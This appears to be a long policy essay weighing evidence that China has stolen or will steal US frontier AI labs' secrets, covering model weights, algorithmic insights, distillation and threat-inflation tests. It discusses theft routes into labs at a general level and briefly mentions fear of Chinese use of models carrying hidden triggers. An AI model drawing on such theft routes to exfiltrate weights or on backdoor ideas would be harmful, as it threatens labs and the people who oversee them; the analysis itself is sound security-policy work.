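# Warnings that China will steal frontier AI secrets: what the evidence since 2024 supports

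## What could be stolen, and how an inflated threat is recognised

Since 2024, researchers, company executives and officials have warned that the leading American AI developers cannot keep their secrets from the Chinese state, and some believe China has already stolen them. Others say the evidence does not justify this much alarm.

The developers are frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the best capability available. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has also taken up the warnings, concluding in a joint November 2026 report on Chinese AI models that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

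The word "extracted" can mean copying a finished model, learning how to build one, or asking a model questions and keeping the answers. These differ in difficulty and in what the thief ends up with, so evidence that one has happened is only weak evidence that another has.

### What a thief could take

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored as a file. The research organisation RAND (2024) singled out weights for protection because they contain the result of everything the lab spent on chips, data and research. Training alone reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the file avoids that spending and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the layout of the network before training. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word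 or a piece of one), and a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Once the thief is running a copy, the lab cannot refuse a request or close an account.

To steal a model's weights, someone has to reach the machines that hold them and copy out terabytes of data, which is easier to notice than the theft of a memo. But a lab that sells access to its model around the clock cannot keep the weights offline, which makes them easier to steal. According to RAND, a leading model had already leaked irreversibly once, and perhaps twice, with examples from Meta and the French company Mistral. A stolen copy does not improve, so a thief who cannot train models has to steal again to get a newer one.

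Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods and know-how for building better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, calls them "algorithmic insights" and gives a rough measure of their value. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a lab that acquired everything a rival had learned over two years could match the rival's performance with an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need. That potential saving explains why people worry about the theft of more than model weights. However, the rate is an average that includes published methods, so it does not measure what theft alone would save.

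These secrets are much harder to guard than weights. They sit in code on developers' hard drives, in documents, in chat messages and in people's heads, and an outsider could learn some of them from a conversation or a glance at a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an attacker could get them. The experts they consulted rated spying through people, and exploiting lapses by staff, as highly feasible for all attackers, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. A chat at a conference leaves no trace in a server log, so a lack of known cases is less reassuring here than it would be for weights.

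On the other hand, a stolen method gives the thief nothing to run until someone finds the chips and data and does the training. But the advantage it gives carries over from one model to the next, unlike that of a copied model file.

The last asset is a model's outputs, the answers it gives to users. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, records the replies, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the stronger model shows its reasoning, the developer can copy that as well as the answers. The developer gets these outputs as a customer, perhaps under a false name, without breaking into anything. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to Chinese firms using it on a huge scale in breach of the American companies' terms.

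Distillation gives the copier training data. This can make development faster and cheaper, as the agencies argue, but the copier does not get the original model's weights or training recipe and still needs the means to train a capable model of its own.

### Who does the taking

State-directed theft is theft that a government orders or runs. A firm that copies an American model to save money does not fit this definition, nor does an engineer who takes files to found a start-up. Their home government may tolerate or even reward them without having asked them to do it.

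Official statements do not always make clear which of these is meant. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that six Chinese companies had distilled American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a judgement that the government probably knew, which is a weaker claim than that it directed the companies. Who directed a theft affects which protections would help. Stricter checks on new accounts might stop a firm that buys access through a middleman, but would not stop an intelligence service that has recruited an employee. The distinction matters less for where stolen material ends up, because a company in a one-party state may be unable to refuse the government whatever it holds.

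### What scholars mean by threat inflation

The sceptics are alleging what political scientists call threat inflation. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define it as an attempt by elites to create concern about a threat "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". The standard American examples are the "missile gap" of 1960, which turned out to favour the United States, and the case for invading Iraq in 2003, whose central claims about weapons proved false.

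The difficulty is in the phrase "disinterested analysis", since a reader rarely has one to hand. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offered four signs that separate inflation from ordinary caution:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible;
- worst-case answers to a whole series of questions that have little to do with one another;
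- a double standard in weighing intelligence, so that alarming reports get an easier hearing;
- circular reasoning, as when a government's hostile intentions prove that it has weapons and the weapons prove the intentions.

The second and subtlest sign is that an analyst reaches the worst case on every question. An honest analyst who examines ten separate questions should find some bad answers and some that are not so bad, so finding the worst case on all ten suggests that somebody chose those answers.

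Scholars disagree about whether threat inflation requires bad faith. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, reserves the term for people who knowingly exaggerate, and uses "threat emphasis" when the speaker sincerely believes the danger is massive. She concedes that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing the speaker's intentions. A chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes the broader view that inflation need not involve lying. In its example, someone tells a beginner on the gentle slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches burying skiers in the Canadian Rockies. The account is true but leaves out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire. The broader view is more useful for judging warnings about AI, because outsiders can examine a claim but seldom the motive behind it.

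In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, applied the idea to computer security. They examined the most influential American warnings of the day to see what evidence supported them.

A commission convened by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in December 2008 that America was losing a hidden battle in cyberspace. It listed some cases of espionage and reported that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins likened a probe to trying a doorknob to see whether it is locked. Any amateur can do it, and the number of probes doesn't show how many break-ins occurred. The commission also made a graver claim, that opponents had mapped America's weak points and planned attacks, but Brito and Watkins found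 no evidence for it that a reader could review.

They had a similar complaint about *Cyber War* (2010), a bestseller by the former White House adviser Richard Clarke and Robert Knake. Clarke and Knake describe refinery fires, train derailments and a national blackout. But most of their checkable evidence concerns denial-of-service attacks, such as those on Estonia and Georgia, which flood a website with requests until it stops responding. These attacks are not evidence that anyone can cause the physical damage the book describes. Clarke and Knake also linked the American blackout of 2003 to a computer worm, although in 2004 the official inquiry had ruled out malicious software.

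Brito and Watkins described how much money was at stake in cybersecurity. Analysts expected the federal government to spend $10.5 billion a year on information security by 2015, defence contractors were opening cybersecurity divisions, and communities in 18 states competed to host the military's new Cyber Command. They concluded that the country might be experiencing threat inflation.

Brito and Watkins wrote that they had no doubt cyber threats existed, and they named espionage and denial of service as the problems for which there was real evidence. Later sceptics mostly took the same position. *The Cyberskeptics*, a Cato Institute reading list, includes a 2015 book by Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, who studied actual incidents and found that states used cyber attacks sparingly and without lasting effect. The sceptics' doubts were mainly about cyber *war*. Stealing AI secrets is espionage,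 which Brito and Watkins conceded was a real problem, so their scepticism does not fully apply to it.

### Six tests

Six questions come out of this literature. No author lists them together, but each is based on an objection that at least one author raised.

1. Can the public check the evidence? Brito and Watkins warned against taking the word of officials with secret access as the only proof of a threat. The question is a live one: the House Homeland Security Committee put part of its 2026 case in a classified annex, which may be excellent and which outsiders cannot weigh.

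2. Does the speaker merge distinct dangers? Evidence of espionage is not evidence of sabotage. With AI, the equivalent slip is to cite distillation as proof that China has the weights.

3. Does the worst case appear as the expected case? The thing to look for is a probability, or at least some reason to think the bad outcome likely as well as possible.

4. Do the sources cite each other? Five articles that go back to one unnamed official amount to one source, and the only way to find out is to follow each claim to where it began.

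5. Does the speaker gain from alarm? The Cato Institute chapter describes how agencies defend budgets with talk of danger and how defence analysts need threats in order to stay relevant, and calls the usual result selective speech, which need not be dishonest. Calm has its beneficiaries as well. Brito and Watkins were arguing against hasty regulation of the internet, and a company that wants light rules has a reason to play a threat down.

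6. Do deadlines and wartime analogies stand in for evidence? There is nothing wrong with an analogy that illustrates a case. The test is to take it away and see how much of the case remains.

### The logic bombs in the power grid

One claim that Brito and Watkins examined in 2011 is similar enough to the warnings about AI theft to be a good test case. Clarke and Knake had written that countries such as China had "laced U.S. infrastructure with logic bombs", meaning that hackers had entered the control systems of utilities and left programs there, ready to do damage on command. In April 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* had run a front-page story making much the same claim.

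The public could not check the claim. The newspaper relied on anonymous intelligence officials for its account of the intrusions, and Clarke and Knake were tentative, writing that security agencies "seem to have found them all over our electric grid". They also treated several different dangers as one. The verifiable incidents in their book were espionage and denial-of-service attacks, and an intruder who can read a utility's files is still far from being able to burn out its generators.

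Their worst case was an attack that kills several thousand Americans and leaves cities without food. They said that several states could do such damage in fifteen minutes and that "these are not hypotheticals", but they gave no probability. They suggested that evidence of greater capabilities was lacking because attackers "did not want to reveal their more sophisticated capabilities, yet". By that reasoning, a year with few attacks is as alarming as one with many, which is close to the circularity that Kaufmann described.

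The claims about the American grid came from a few unnamed people, although a book, two newspapers and two members of Congress seemed to agree on them. The *Journal* had also quoted a CIA official, Tom Donahue, who said publicly that cyber attacks had caused power cuts abroad. Clarke and Knake used the same statement to argue that hackers had blacked out part of Brazil in 2007. Three Brazilian investigations, by the utility, the grid operator and the regulator, attributed the blackout to soot and dust on the insulators. A congresswoman quoted the *Journal* story at a hearing in July 2009. The *New York Times* review of the book in April 2010 cited the same story in the book's support, and that June Senator Susan Collins cited the press reports on the Senate floor when she introduced a bill.

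Several of the speakers had something to gain. Clarke had a security consulting business. Mike McConnell, a former head of the National Security Agency, said on television that foreign hackers could cause a blackout. He was by then a vice president of Booz Allen Hamilton, one of the ten largest federal contractors in information technology. He also used the language of war, in his often repeated line that if the nation fought a cyberwar today "we would lose". The interests of the anonymous officials are unknown.

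The claim fails all six tests, but there was some truth in it. In February 2024 American security agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had gained access to the networks of energy, water and transport operators, and judged that the group wanted to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. The intruders worked mainly through valid accounts and the systems' own tools, which is different from planting bombs, and the report does not prove what officials knew in 2009. But it would have been a serious mistake to conclude from the six failed tests that the grid was safe.

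### The reply to Brito and Watkins

A critic made roughly this point at the time in *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He agreed that Clarke's book had technical errors and a somewhat hysterical tone, that the government classified too much, and that contractors had entered the field in large numbers for the money. But he argued that none of this made the threat unreal. Researchers had been discussing the same problems long before the contractors arrived.

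He also reversed the doorknob comparison, arguing that if someone rattles your doorknob thousands of times a day, you live in a bad neighbourhood. Both sides are right, because the rattling shows that people want to get in, whereas Brito and Watkins were asking whether anyone had got in.

His argument about proof is more contestable. He wrote that demanding hard numbers before acting would be like demanding an open and accurate count of foreign spies before funding the CIA, when we rely on experts in spycraft for that judgment. This is reasonable up to a point, since no government could run counter-intelligence on published data alone, but an intelligence official also vouched for the Brazilian blackout story. He also argued that whatever can happen by accident can happen on purpose, so the 2003 blackout showed what an attacker might do. This establishes that an attack is possible but not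 how likely it is, a gap the third test is meant to expose.

Brito and Watkins wanted the government to declassify its evidence, and the people they criticised, including Clarke, Knake and the think-tank commission, also complained of overclassification. But there are good reasons for secrecy as well as bad ones. An agency that has found an intruder may want to keep watching, and a company that has lost something valuable may want to keep the loss from its investors. Outsiders can't tell whether secret evidence is strong or weak, so they may have to judge the person presenting it. The *New York Times* reviewer was willing to trust Clarke partly because Clarke had correctly warned two administrations about al-Qaeda before September 2001.

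A failed test is therefore a reason to give little weight to the claim as the speaker has made it, but even six failures would not show that the claim is false. A careful speaker with nothing to gain can also be wrong.

The evidence for a warning needs its own scale, separate from how the warning is delivered. A claim is *documented* when a record that outsiders can check shows it to be true, such as trial evidence, published code or a company's detailed account of a break-in. It is *inferred* when someone reasons to it from such records, and *asserted* when a speaker states it without either the records or the reasoning. An official announcement documents only that officials made a claim, so the claim itself still needs a grade.

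A claim's grade can also change. Brito and Watkins saw Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in June 2010, as exactly the type of evidence the public should ask for. Researchers had taken the code apart and anyone with the skill could examine it, so it was documented that the worm attacked a particular kind of Siemens industrial controller. In 2011 it was a widely shared inference that a state had built the worm to damage Iran's nuclear programme. Someone who had said in 2009 that such a weapon existed, but could not show it, would have been making a bare assertion, though it might well have been true.

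## The view that Chinese intelligence is already inside the labs

The most alarming version of the warning is that China has already stolen the labs' secrets, or was bound to steal them soon after 2024. Its best-known advocates are the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security. Their claims differ in important ways.

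### Aschenbrenner's warning

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems until the company dismissed him in the spring of 2024. That June he published Situational Awareness, a series of essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI that could do all the work of an AI researcher. He thought AGI might arrive by 2027 and quickly lead to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which would decide the military balance between states. One essay, "Lock Down the Labs", is about espionage.

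If he was right about superintelligence, the methods for building it were as sensitive as the plans for a bomber or a submarine. Yet he wrote that the labs had little better than "random startup security". Thousands of people knew the most important secrets, and the labs hardly checked their backgrounds. Staff gossiped at parties in San Francisco and kept documents on online services that were easy to hack. A spy could learn things by looking through the office windows, and a Chinese company could hire someone who knew the secrets.

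Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, released alongside the essays, he said that in 2023 he had written a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" against foreign theft. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he showed the memo to members of the board. He said OpenAI cited the memo as a major reason for firing him but told employees that he had leaked information.

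Aschenbrenner thought the theft of model weights would matter a great deal once a model could do AI research, because a thief could then run many copies of it and catch up from far behind. Until then, he thought, a copy of GPT-4 without the methods used to train it would do little for China. He saw algorithmic secrets as the urgent problem, since the labs were already working out the methods that would lead to AGI. He predicted that within 12 to 24 months the labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China, and that the damage would be irreversible. That period ended in June 2026, and the progress of Chinese models is the main evidence on whether he was right.

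This was mostly a forecast, although he wrote that the labs were already leaking useful methods "all over the place" and called the arrest of a former Google engineer "probably just the tip of the iceberg". He also thought the secrets could be protected. He noted that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and he guessed that only dozens of people at a lab needed to know the details of any one breakthrough.

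### How he reached 10x to 100x

Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing the secrets could be worth as much to China as having a training cluster (the linked chips on which a lab trains a model) 10 to 100 times larger.

The calculation begins in Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of the series. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, he put the gain from better algorithms at about half an order of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so half of one is the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Each year a lab can reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computing power it needed the year before. The gains multiply, so a lead of *n* years is worth a factor of 10^(*n*/2):

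- a two-year lead is worth 10 times the computing power;
- a three-year lead is worth about 32 times;
- a four-year lead is worth 100 times.

He told Patel, using the same calculation, that "a few years of lead" would be equivalent to a cluster 10 to 30, or 100, times bigger. His annual rate is close to RAND's, and RAND's would make a four-year lead equivalent to 64 times the computing power. Both rates describe language models over the same years, so their agreement does little to confirm either.

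The length of the lead is a weaker part of the calculation. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be "years ahead" if they kept their secrets, but he did not derive this from anything. The calculation also assumes that Chinese researchers would not discover any of the improvements themselves and that nobody would publish them. If they made up one year of a three-year lead on their own, the stolen secrets would be equivalent to 10 times as much computing power instead of 32 times.

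The annual rate is also much less certain than it looks. Epoch AI's later essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to 50-fold. A two-year lead would be worth 100 times the computing power at the tenfold rate, but only four times at the twofold rate.

The Epoch AI essay attributes much of the improvement to better training data, which a spy could not pass on in a conversation. Much of the rest may come from a few methods that work better at larger scale. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was never a secret because Google published it. In one experiment, its advantage over an older design grew from 6.3 times to 26 times as the training computation grew thirtyfold. A thief with fewer chips would get less out of such a method.

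Aschenbrenner had another argument that does not depend on the multiplier. The labs were running out of internet text to train on, and he thought they would need a new method to get past this "data wall". His example was AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated human players and then became superhuman by playing against itself. He argued that a country without an equivalent of that second step would be stuck however many chips it had. If so, stealing one idea might be worth more than having more chips, although this too assumes that Chinese researchers would not find the idea themselves.

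Patel asked Aschenbrenner why China would find the idea so hard to work out if it would fit on the back of a napkin, and what there was to copy if it depended on the intuition of a few gifted researchers. Aschenbrenner answers most fully in a footnote in the *The Free World Must Prevail* section of Situational Awareness. He argues that running a large training job takes practical skill that is hard to write down, but that Chinese labs already had this skill and lacked the recipe, which someone could explain in an hour's call. This answers Patel's second question better than his first, because engineers skilled enough to use the recipe straight away might well have found something similar on their own.

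### Andreessen's nightly downloads

"Lock Down the Labs" also quotes Marc Andreessen, who made a much stronger claim. In March 2024 he called the American labs "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" and suggested that a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug devices into laptops. He wrote that he assumed every lab was "fully penetrated" and that their research and code went to China in "nightly downloads".

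He called it an assumption and cited no incident or source. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) describes the quarrel behind it. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, had defended the company's decision to publish less of its research. Andreessen replied that if AGI was like the atomic bomb, the government should nationalise OpenAI immediately. He later explained that he did not want this and was mocking the case for keeping AI closed. He may have believed what he said about the downloads, but he said it to win an argument about keeping AI closed. Elon Musk added that it "would certainly be easy" for a state to steal the labs' work, which is a claim about how hard theft would be, not whether it has happened. Aschenbrenner quoted Andreessen without this background.

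Andreessen's firm has since used the same idea to argue for open models. The summary of a podcast with his co-founder, a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), says that secrecy "was always a delusion" because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. Aschenbrenner held much the same belief about the labs but concluded that they should tighten their security.

### Gladstone's conclusion

Harris and Harris (2025) give the fullest statement of the view in *America's Superintelligence Project*, which Gladstone AI published in April after a year of work and more than 100 interviews, many with unnamed people. "All of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated," they wrote, referring to the Chinese Communist Party. They added that other powers had probably got in too.

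A former defence official with long experience of counter-intelligence had given them the same assessment. They advised readers to assume that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret that any American lab knows, and has passed them to China's leading AI companies. They thought the recipients probably included Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance, but said in a footnote that they had "no specific information" about which companies had received the secrets.

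Harris and Harris concluded that if this is right, America has no lead to protect. They added that a breakthrough at an American lab might reach the Chinese government before the US government, since American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies. They also described a possible end to the race in which China waits until a lab approaches superintelligence, then takes what it needs, sabotages the lab and finishes the work at home. Some of the security specialists they interviewed, including former officers of the National Security Agency, thought this was the most likely outcome.

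Some of Gladstone's sources said that theft had already happened. In its earlier investigation, which ended in early 2024, lab insiders said that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A former senior intelligence official told Gladstone of secret cases in which China had obtained unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students. Either claim would be strong evidence if outsiders could check it, but they can't without names, dates or documents.

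They also listed public cases to show that the insiders' fears "were justified". Chinese hackers had sent spear-phishing messages to OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer had taken AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, and state-backed hackers had obtained a Microsoft key that gave access to customers' data. These cases are much easier to check, but none shows the Chinese state taking a frontier model's weights or reading a lab's research every night.

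### The argument, premise by premise

Aschenbrenner, Andreessen and the Harrises lean on different parts of one argument. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. China steals foreign technology on a large scale. *Documented.*
2. AI is the technology it most wants to steal. *Inferred.*
3. The labs are too weak to keep a determined state out. *Inferred.*
4. Chinese authorities can put pressure on people who work in the labs. *Documented* as a general practice, *inferred* for the labs.
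5. Therefore China has already stolen the labs' secrets. *Inferred* in its modest form, *asserted* in its total form.

The first premise is the strongest. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Lohn (2026) reviewed a record that includes the Titan Rain attacks on the American government and defence contractors more than twenty years ago, and Operation Aurora, which took intellectual property from American technology companies in 2009. Aschenbrenner also cited the FBI director's statement that China's hacking programme was larger than that of every other major nation combined. That comparison is an official's assertion, but the premise does not depend on it.

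The second premise is less certain than it sounds. Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, said in April 2026 that China's motives for stealing AI had been "limited" until recently. Lohn said they were growing because the best models had become useful for hacking and because Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public, which meant China would have to steal it to find out what it could do.

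Even then he called China's incentives "mixed". Beijing blocks American AI services and had not yet bought the American chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. It may fear depending on technology that America could cut off, or using models with hidden triggers. But Chinese companies have smuggled in chips worth billions of dollars, and the leading American labs accuse China of training models on their outputs. If Lohn is right about the timing, China had less motive to steal in 2024 and early 2025, when Andreessen and the Harrises were describing the labs as thoroughly penetrated.

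For the third premise, Aschenbrenner relied partly on Google DeepMind's safety framework, which sets out security levels from 0 to 4. He read it as an admission that the company was at level 0. Harris and Harris reported a former OpenAI researcher's account of two flaws that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable weights and copy them out. The researcher said the flaws went unfixed for months. This is good reason to think security was poor, though it rests on one reading of a company document and one unnamed witness.

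The fourth premise combines a known practice with a guess about its extent. Lohn noted that China has drawn AI researchers home with rewards, through its Thousand Talents recruitment programme, and with threats, citing Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to make people abroad return. Harris and Harris described escalating pressure on people with family in China, which starts with a relative's career or medical care and can end with a relative's imprisonment. Their sources said this pressure also reaches some American citizens of Chinese origin. A senior researcher told them that a "pretty high portion" of staff at the leading labs were Chinese nationals.

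This shows how many people China might try to pressure, but not how many it has pressured or how many gave in. An employee's nationality is not evidence that the employee is a spy. Lohn's examples are also about getting people to move to China, not about getting them to stay in their jobs and pass on secrets.

### From "could easily" to "almost certainly has"

Under the first four premises, China has the means, a motive and an opportunity. That makes theft likely but does not show that it happened. Harris and Harris go further and advise readers to assume that China knows everything. Their reason, that the secrets "clearly aren't hard for them to steal under current conditions", only describes what China could do.

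Assuming that Chinese intelligence is already inside is a sensible precaution for someone designing a secure laboratory. If the assumption is wrong, the planner wastes some money, but a planner who misses a real breach may lose everything. That reasoning applies whatever the odds of a theft, so it doesn't support the Harrises' claim that one has "almost certainly" happened. For that claim, they relied on the former official's judgement and the unnamed insiders.

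One of their sources, a former OpenAI researcher, was more careful. He told them that the company's leaders knew that China "has probably penetrated them and could easily do so in the future", but added that this was "just my guess" and that he had no direct knowledge of what the leaders were thinking.

The best defence of the conclusion is that small chances add up. If, for illustration, there are five labs and China has a one in five chance of getting into each in any year, the chance that it has got into at least one after three years is about 96 per cent. So someone who thinks the labs are only moderately weak should still expect that China has stolen something from one of them.

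But the chance that Chinese intelligence has penetrated all five labs is only about 3 per cent. For that to reach 90 per cent, the yearly chance for each lab would have to be above 70 per cent. This calculation treats the labs as independent, and a shared weakness, such as a flaw in software they all use, would make it more likely that all five had been penetrated. Even so, the case that some lab has been penetrated is much stronger than the case that every lab has. Penetrating a lab also doesn't mean getting all its algorithmic secrets, since a spy may be able to read only one engineer's email.

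These distinctions tend to disappear as the claim spreads. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, repeated the "swiss cheese" line and summarised the Gladstone report. He wrote that the vulnerabilities it documents include Chinese intelligence capabilities that "probably already provide access" to important secrets, including model weights. "Probably" is milder than Gladstone's own wording, but Arnold still presents an informed guess about what China has obtained as a documented weakness.

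### If Beijing was not yet trying hard

One of Aschenbrenner's remarks is hard to reconcile with total penetration. He took comfort that the Chinese leadership "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning that it had not fully grasped how much AGI would matter and so was not yet making its most extreme efforts. He expected that China would later devote billions of dollars and thousands of people to getting into American labs. Until then, he thought, the labs only had to improve their security faster than China increased its spying.

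Yet in the same essay he quoted Andreessen's claim that China was already downloading everything. If that was true, there was little point in warning that the key breakthroughs would leak over the next 12 to 24 months, because they would leak as soon as someone wrote them down.

The two views can both be true. The labs' security may have been so weak that ordinary industrial espionage was enough to take everything, and Aschenbrenner did say the labs were far from able to resist it. Locking down would still have protected future discoveries, which is why the Harrises also recommended it.

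But a government reading all of OpenAI's research would also have read what the company's researchers expected AGI to do, and it should have been among the first to see what was at stake. Perhaps a Chinese agency was collecting the files and nobody senior had noticed their importance. In that case, China had probably gained much less from the stolen secrets than the Harrises assumed when they wrote that the secrets had gone to the country's leading AI companies.

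## The view that labs are targets and need government help

Executives at the frontier labs make a more modest claim than the Harrises. They say foreign spies want their companies' secrets and may already have some of them, and that the government should help keep the spies out. Since they run the companies, they should know more than outsiders about whether anyone has broken in.

### What Amodei said

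Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known statement of this view on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the Council's president, Michael Froman, asks what Anthropic had recommended to the White House. Amodei begins with export controls on chips, which he calls the most important policy for American national security, then turns to government testing of models and, third, to industrial espionage.

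He said that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was "sure that there are folks trying to steal them" and added that "they may be succeeding". He wanted the government to do more to help American companies defend themselves.

Anthropic's own response was the only part of this that Amodei clearly knew at first hand. The company was improving its security under its responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. It also often talked to national security officials when it worried about hackers or disloyal insiders.

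He said he was certain that people were trying to steal secrets just after remarking that China "is known for large-scale industrial espionage", so his certainty seems to be an inference from China's record. He did not describe a single attempt, even in general terms, and "folks" could mean a state's spies or a rival company's. "They may be succeeding" is weaker still, because an executive could say it whether or not he had discovered a theft.

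Some press accounts made the claim stronger. Amodei had said only that there might have been successes in obtaining sensitive information, but Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* reported that he assumed "there have already been successes". TechCrunch's report, which Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets* quotes, stayed fairly close to his words, saying that companies like Anthropic were "almost certainly being targeted".

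Froman also asked about DeepSeek, whose R1 model had alarmed Washington that January. Amodei said that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek was "just another data point on the cost reduction curve". He said its engineers had made the same kind of innovations as the American labs, and that this was what worried him. He may still have suspected theft, but he explained the Chinese model that had caused the most alarm without alleging it.

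### What a $100 million secret could be

Amodei did not give an example of a $100 million secret or explain what the figure measured. He could have meant the computing power a method saves, or the money a lab spent finding it.

Suppose that a few lines of code cut the cost of a training run by 10 per cent. They are worth $100 million to a lab that is planning a $1 billion run. Amodei said that the industry was getting to runs of that size, so his figure is plausible for Anthropic and its closest rivals. The same lines are worth much less to a developer with a smaller budget:

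| Cost of the training run | Saving from a 10 per cent cut |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 million |
| $200 million (roughly the reported cost of Gemini Ultra) | $20 million |
| $5 million (Amodei said DeepSeek spent "a few million") | $500,000 |

No method could save $100 million on a training run that costs $5 million. But the dollar figure understates what a Chinese developer might gain, because export controls make it hard to buy more chips at any price. A 10 per cent saving would let the developer train as if it had 11 per cent more chips.

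The advantage would not last long. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei said, the industry makes the equivalent of a 10 per cent cut every four weeks, since thirteen such cuts reduce a cost to about a quarter. A thief who stole a single $100 million secret would gain about a month. To gain the years Aschenbrenner feared, China would have to steal many such secrets.

The $100 million could instead be what the secret cost to find. If a lab tries fifty ideas at $2 million each and one works, it has spent $100 million on a few lines of code, and a thief gets them without paying for the forty-nine failures. This is plausible too, since Amodei said Anthropic and DeepSeek had each spent billions on research around their models. But a discovery can cost more than it is worth, and a rival may find a cheaper way to the same result.

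Amodei came closest to an example when an audience member asked what would happen if the labs ran out of training data. He said that the shortage had eased in the previous six months because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps and are then trained on that reasoning. OpenAI had built them first, and Anthropic had since made advances of its own. This was the sort of breakthrough that Aschenbrenner expected to get the labs past the "data wall", and it was probably worth far more than $100 million. Yet OpenAI's rivals, including DeepSeek with R1, soon had reasoning models too, and Amodei did not suggest that any of them had stolen the idea.

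A year later, Anthropic exposed about 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error rather than espionage, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The leak was embarrassing, but it was for a product that uses the model, and a rival could not have trained a model with the code.

### What the labs asked for

Four days before Amodei spoke, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its proposals for the government's AI Action Plan. It called the next generations of models "prime targets" for theft because they would be worth billions of dollars and were the product of computing power that export controls denied to some countries. Anthropic said the theft of even one frontier model could "significantly harm the entire export control regime", since the thief would get the benefit of the chips without having them.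 This is a good argument about motive, but Anthropic cited no incident in which someone had tried to steal a model.

Most of Anthropic's eight requests were for information and technical standards. It wanted classified channels for exchanging threat intelligence with the spy agencies, faster security clearances for people in the industry, and new security standards for the computers that train and run models. It also wanted the agencies to make rival countries' AI development a top intelligence priority. These measures would be sensible even if nobody had stolen anything yet, so they do not need much proof of theft to justify them. The requests also suggest that Anthropic did not think its own records showed the whole threat.

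Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, submitted the company's proposals on 13 March. He asked for "classified threat intelligence" about national security risks such as "economic espionage by China". In the same list, he asked for protection from liability and from state laws on frontier models. He also named the theft of model weights as a risk to data centres in allied countries. He cited no incidents, although the spear phishing of OpenAI's staff was already public.

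Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) has the same date and is milder. Google asked for "expanded threat sharing with industry" and for joint research on the security of data centres and chips. That passage does not mention China or the former Google engineer whom prosecutors had charged with stealing the company's AI secrets, though his case was the best public example any of the three companies had.

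The White House published its plan that July. Anthropic welcomed the attention to "security coordination" and wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its own. IST, a technology and security think tank, supported the plan's emphasis on preventing model theft. The labs had won at least a promise of government help without having to show publicly that anyone had stolen from them.

By the end of the year, Anthropic's requests to Congress had changed. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 2 December. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) recommended tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment, and remote access to computing power and models. He also proposed voluntary international standards for trusted AI, but did not ask for help with the security of the labs.

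Chhabra mentioned the loss of secrets only when discussing distillation. He said Chinese labs used it to make up for their shortage of chips, "extracting intellectual property and trade secrets" from American companies. A senator could easily have taken this to mean that China had obtained the labs' unpublished methods, which distillation does not provide.

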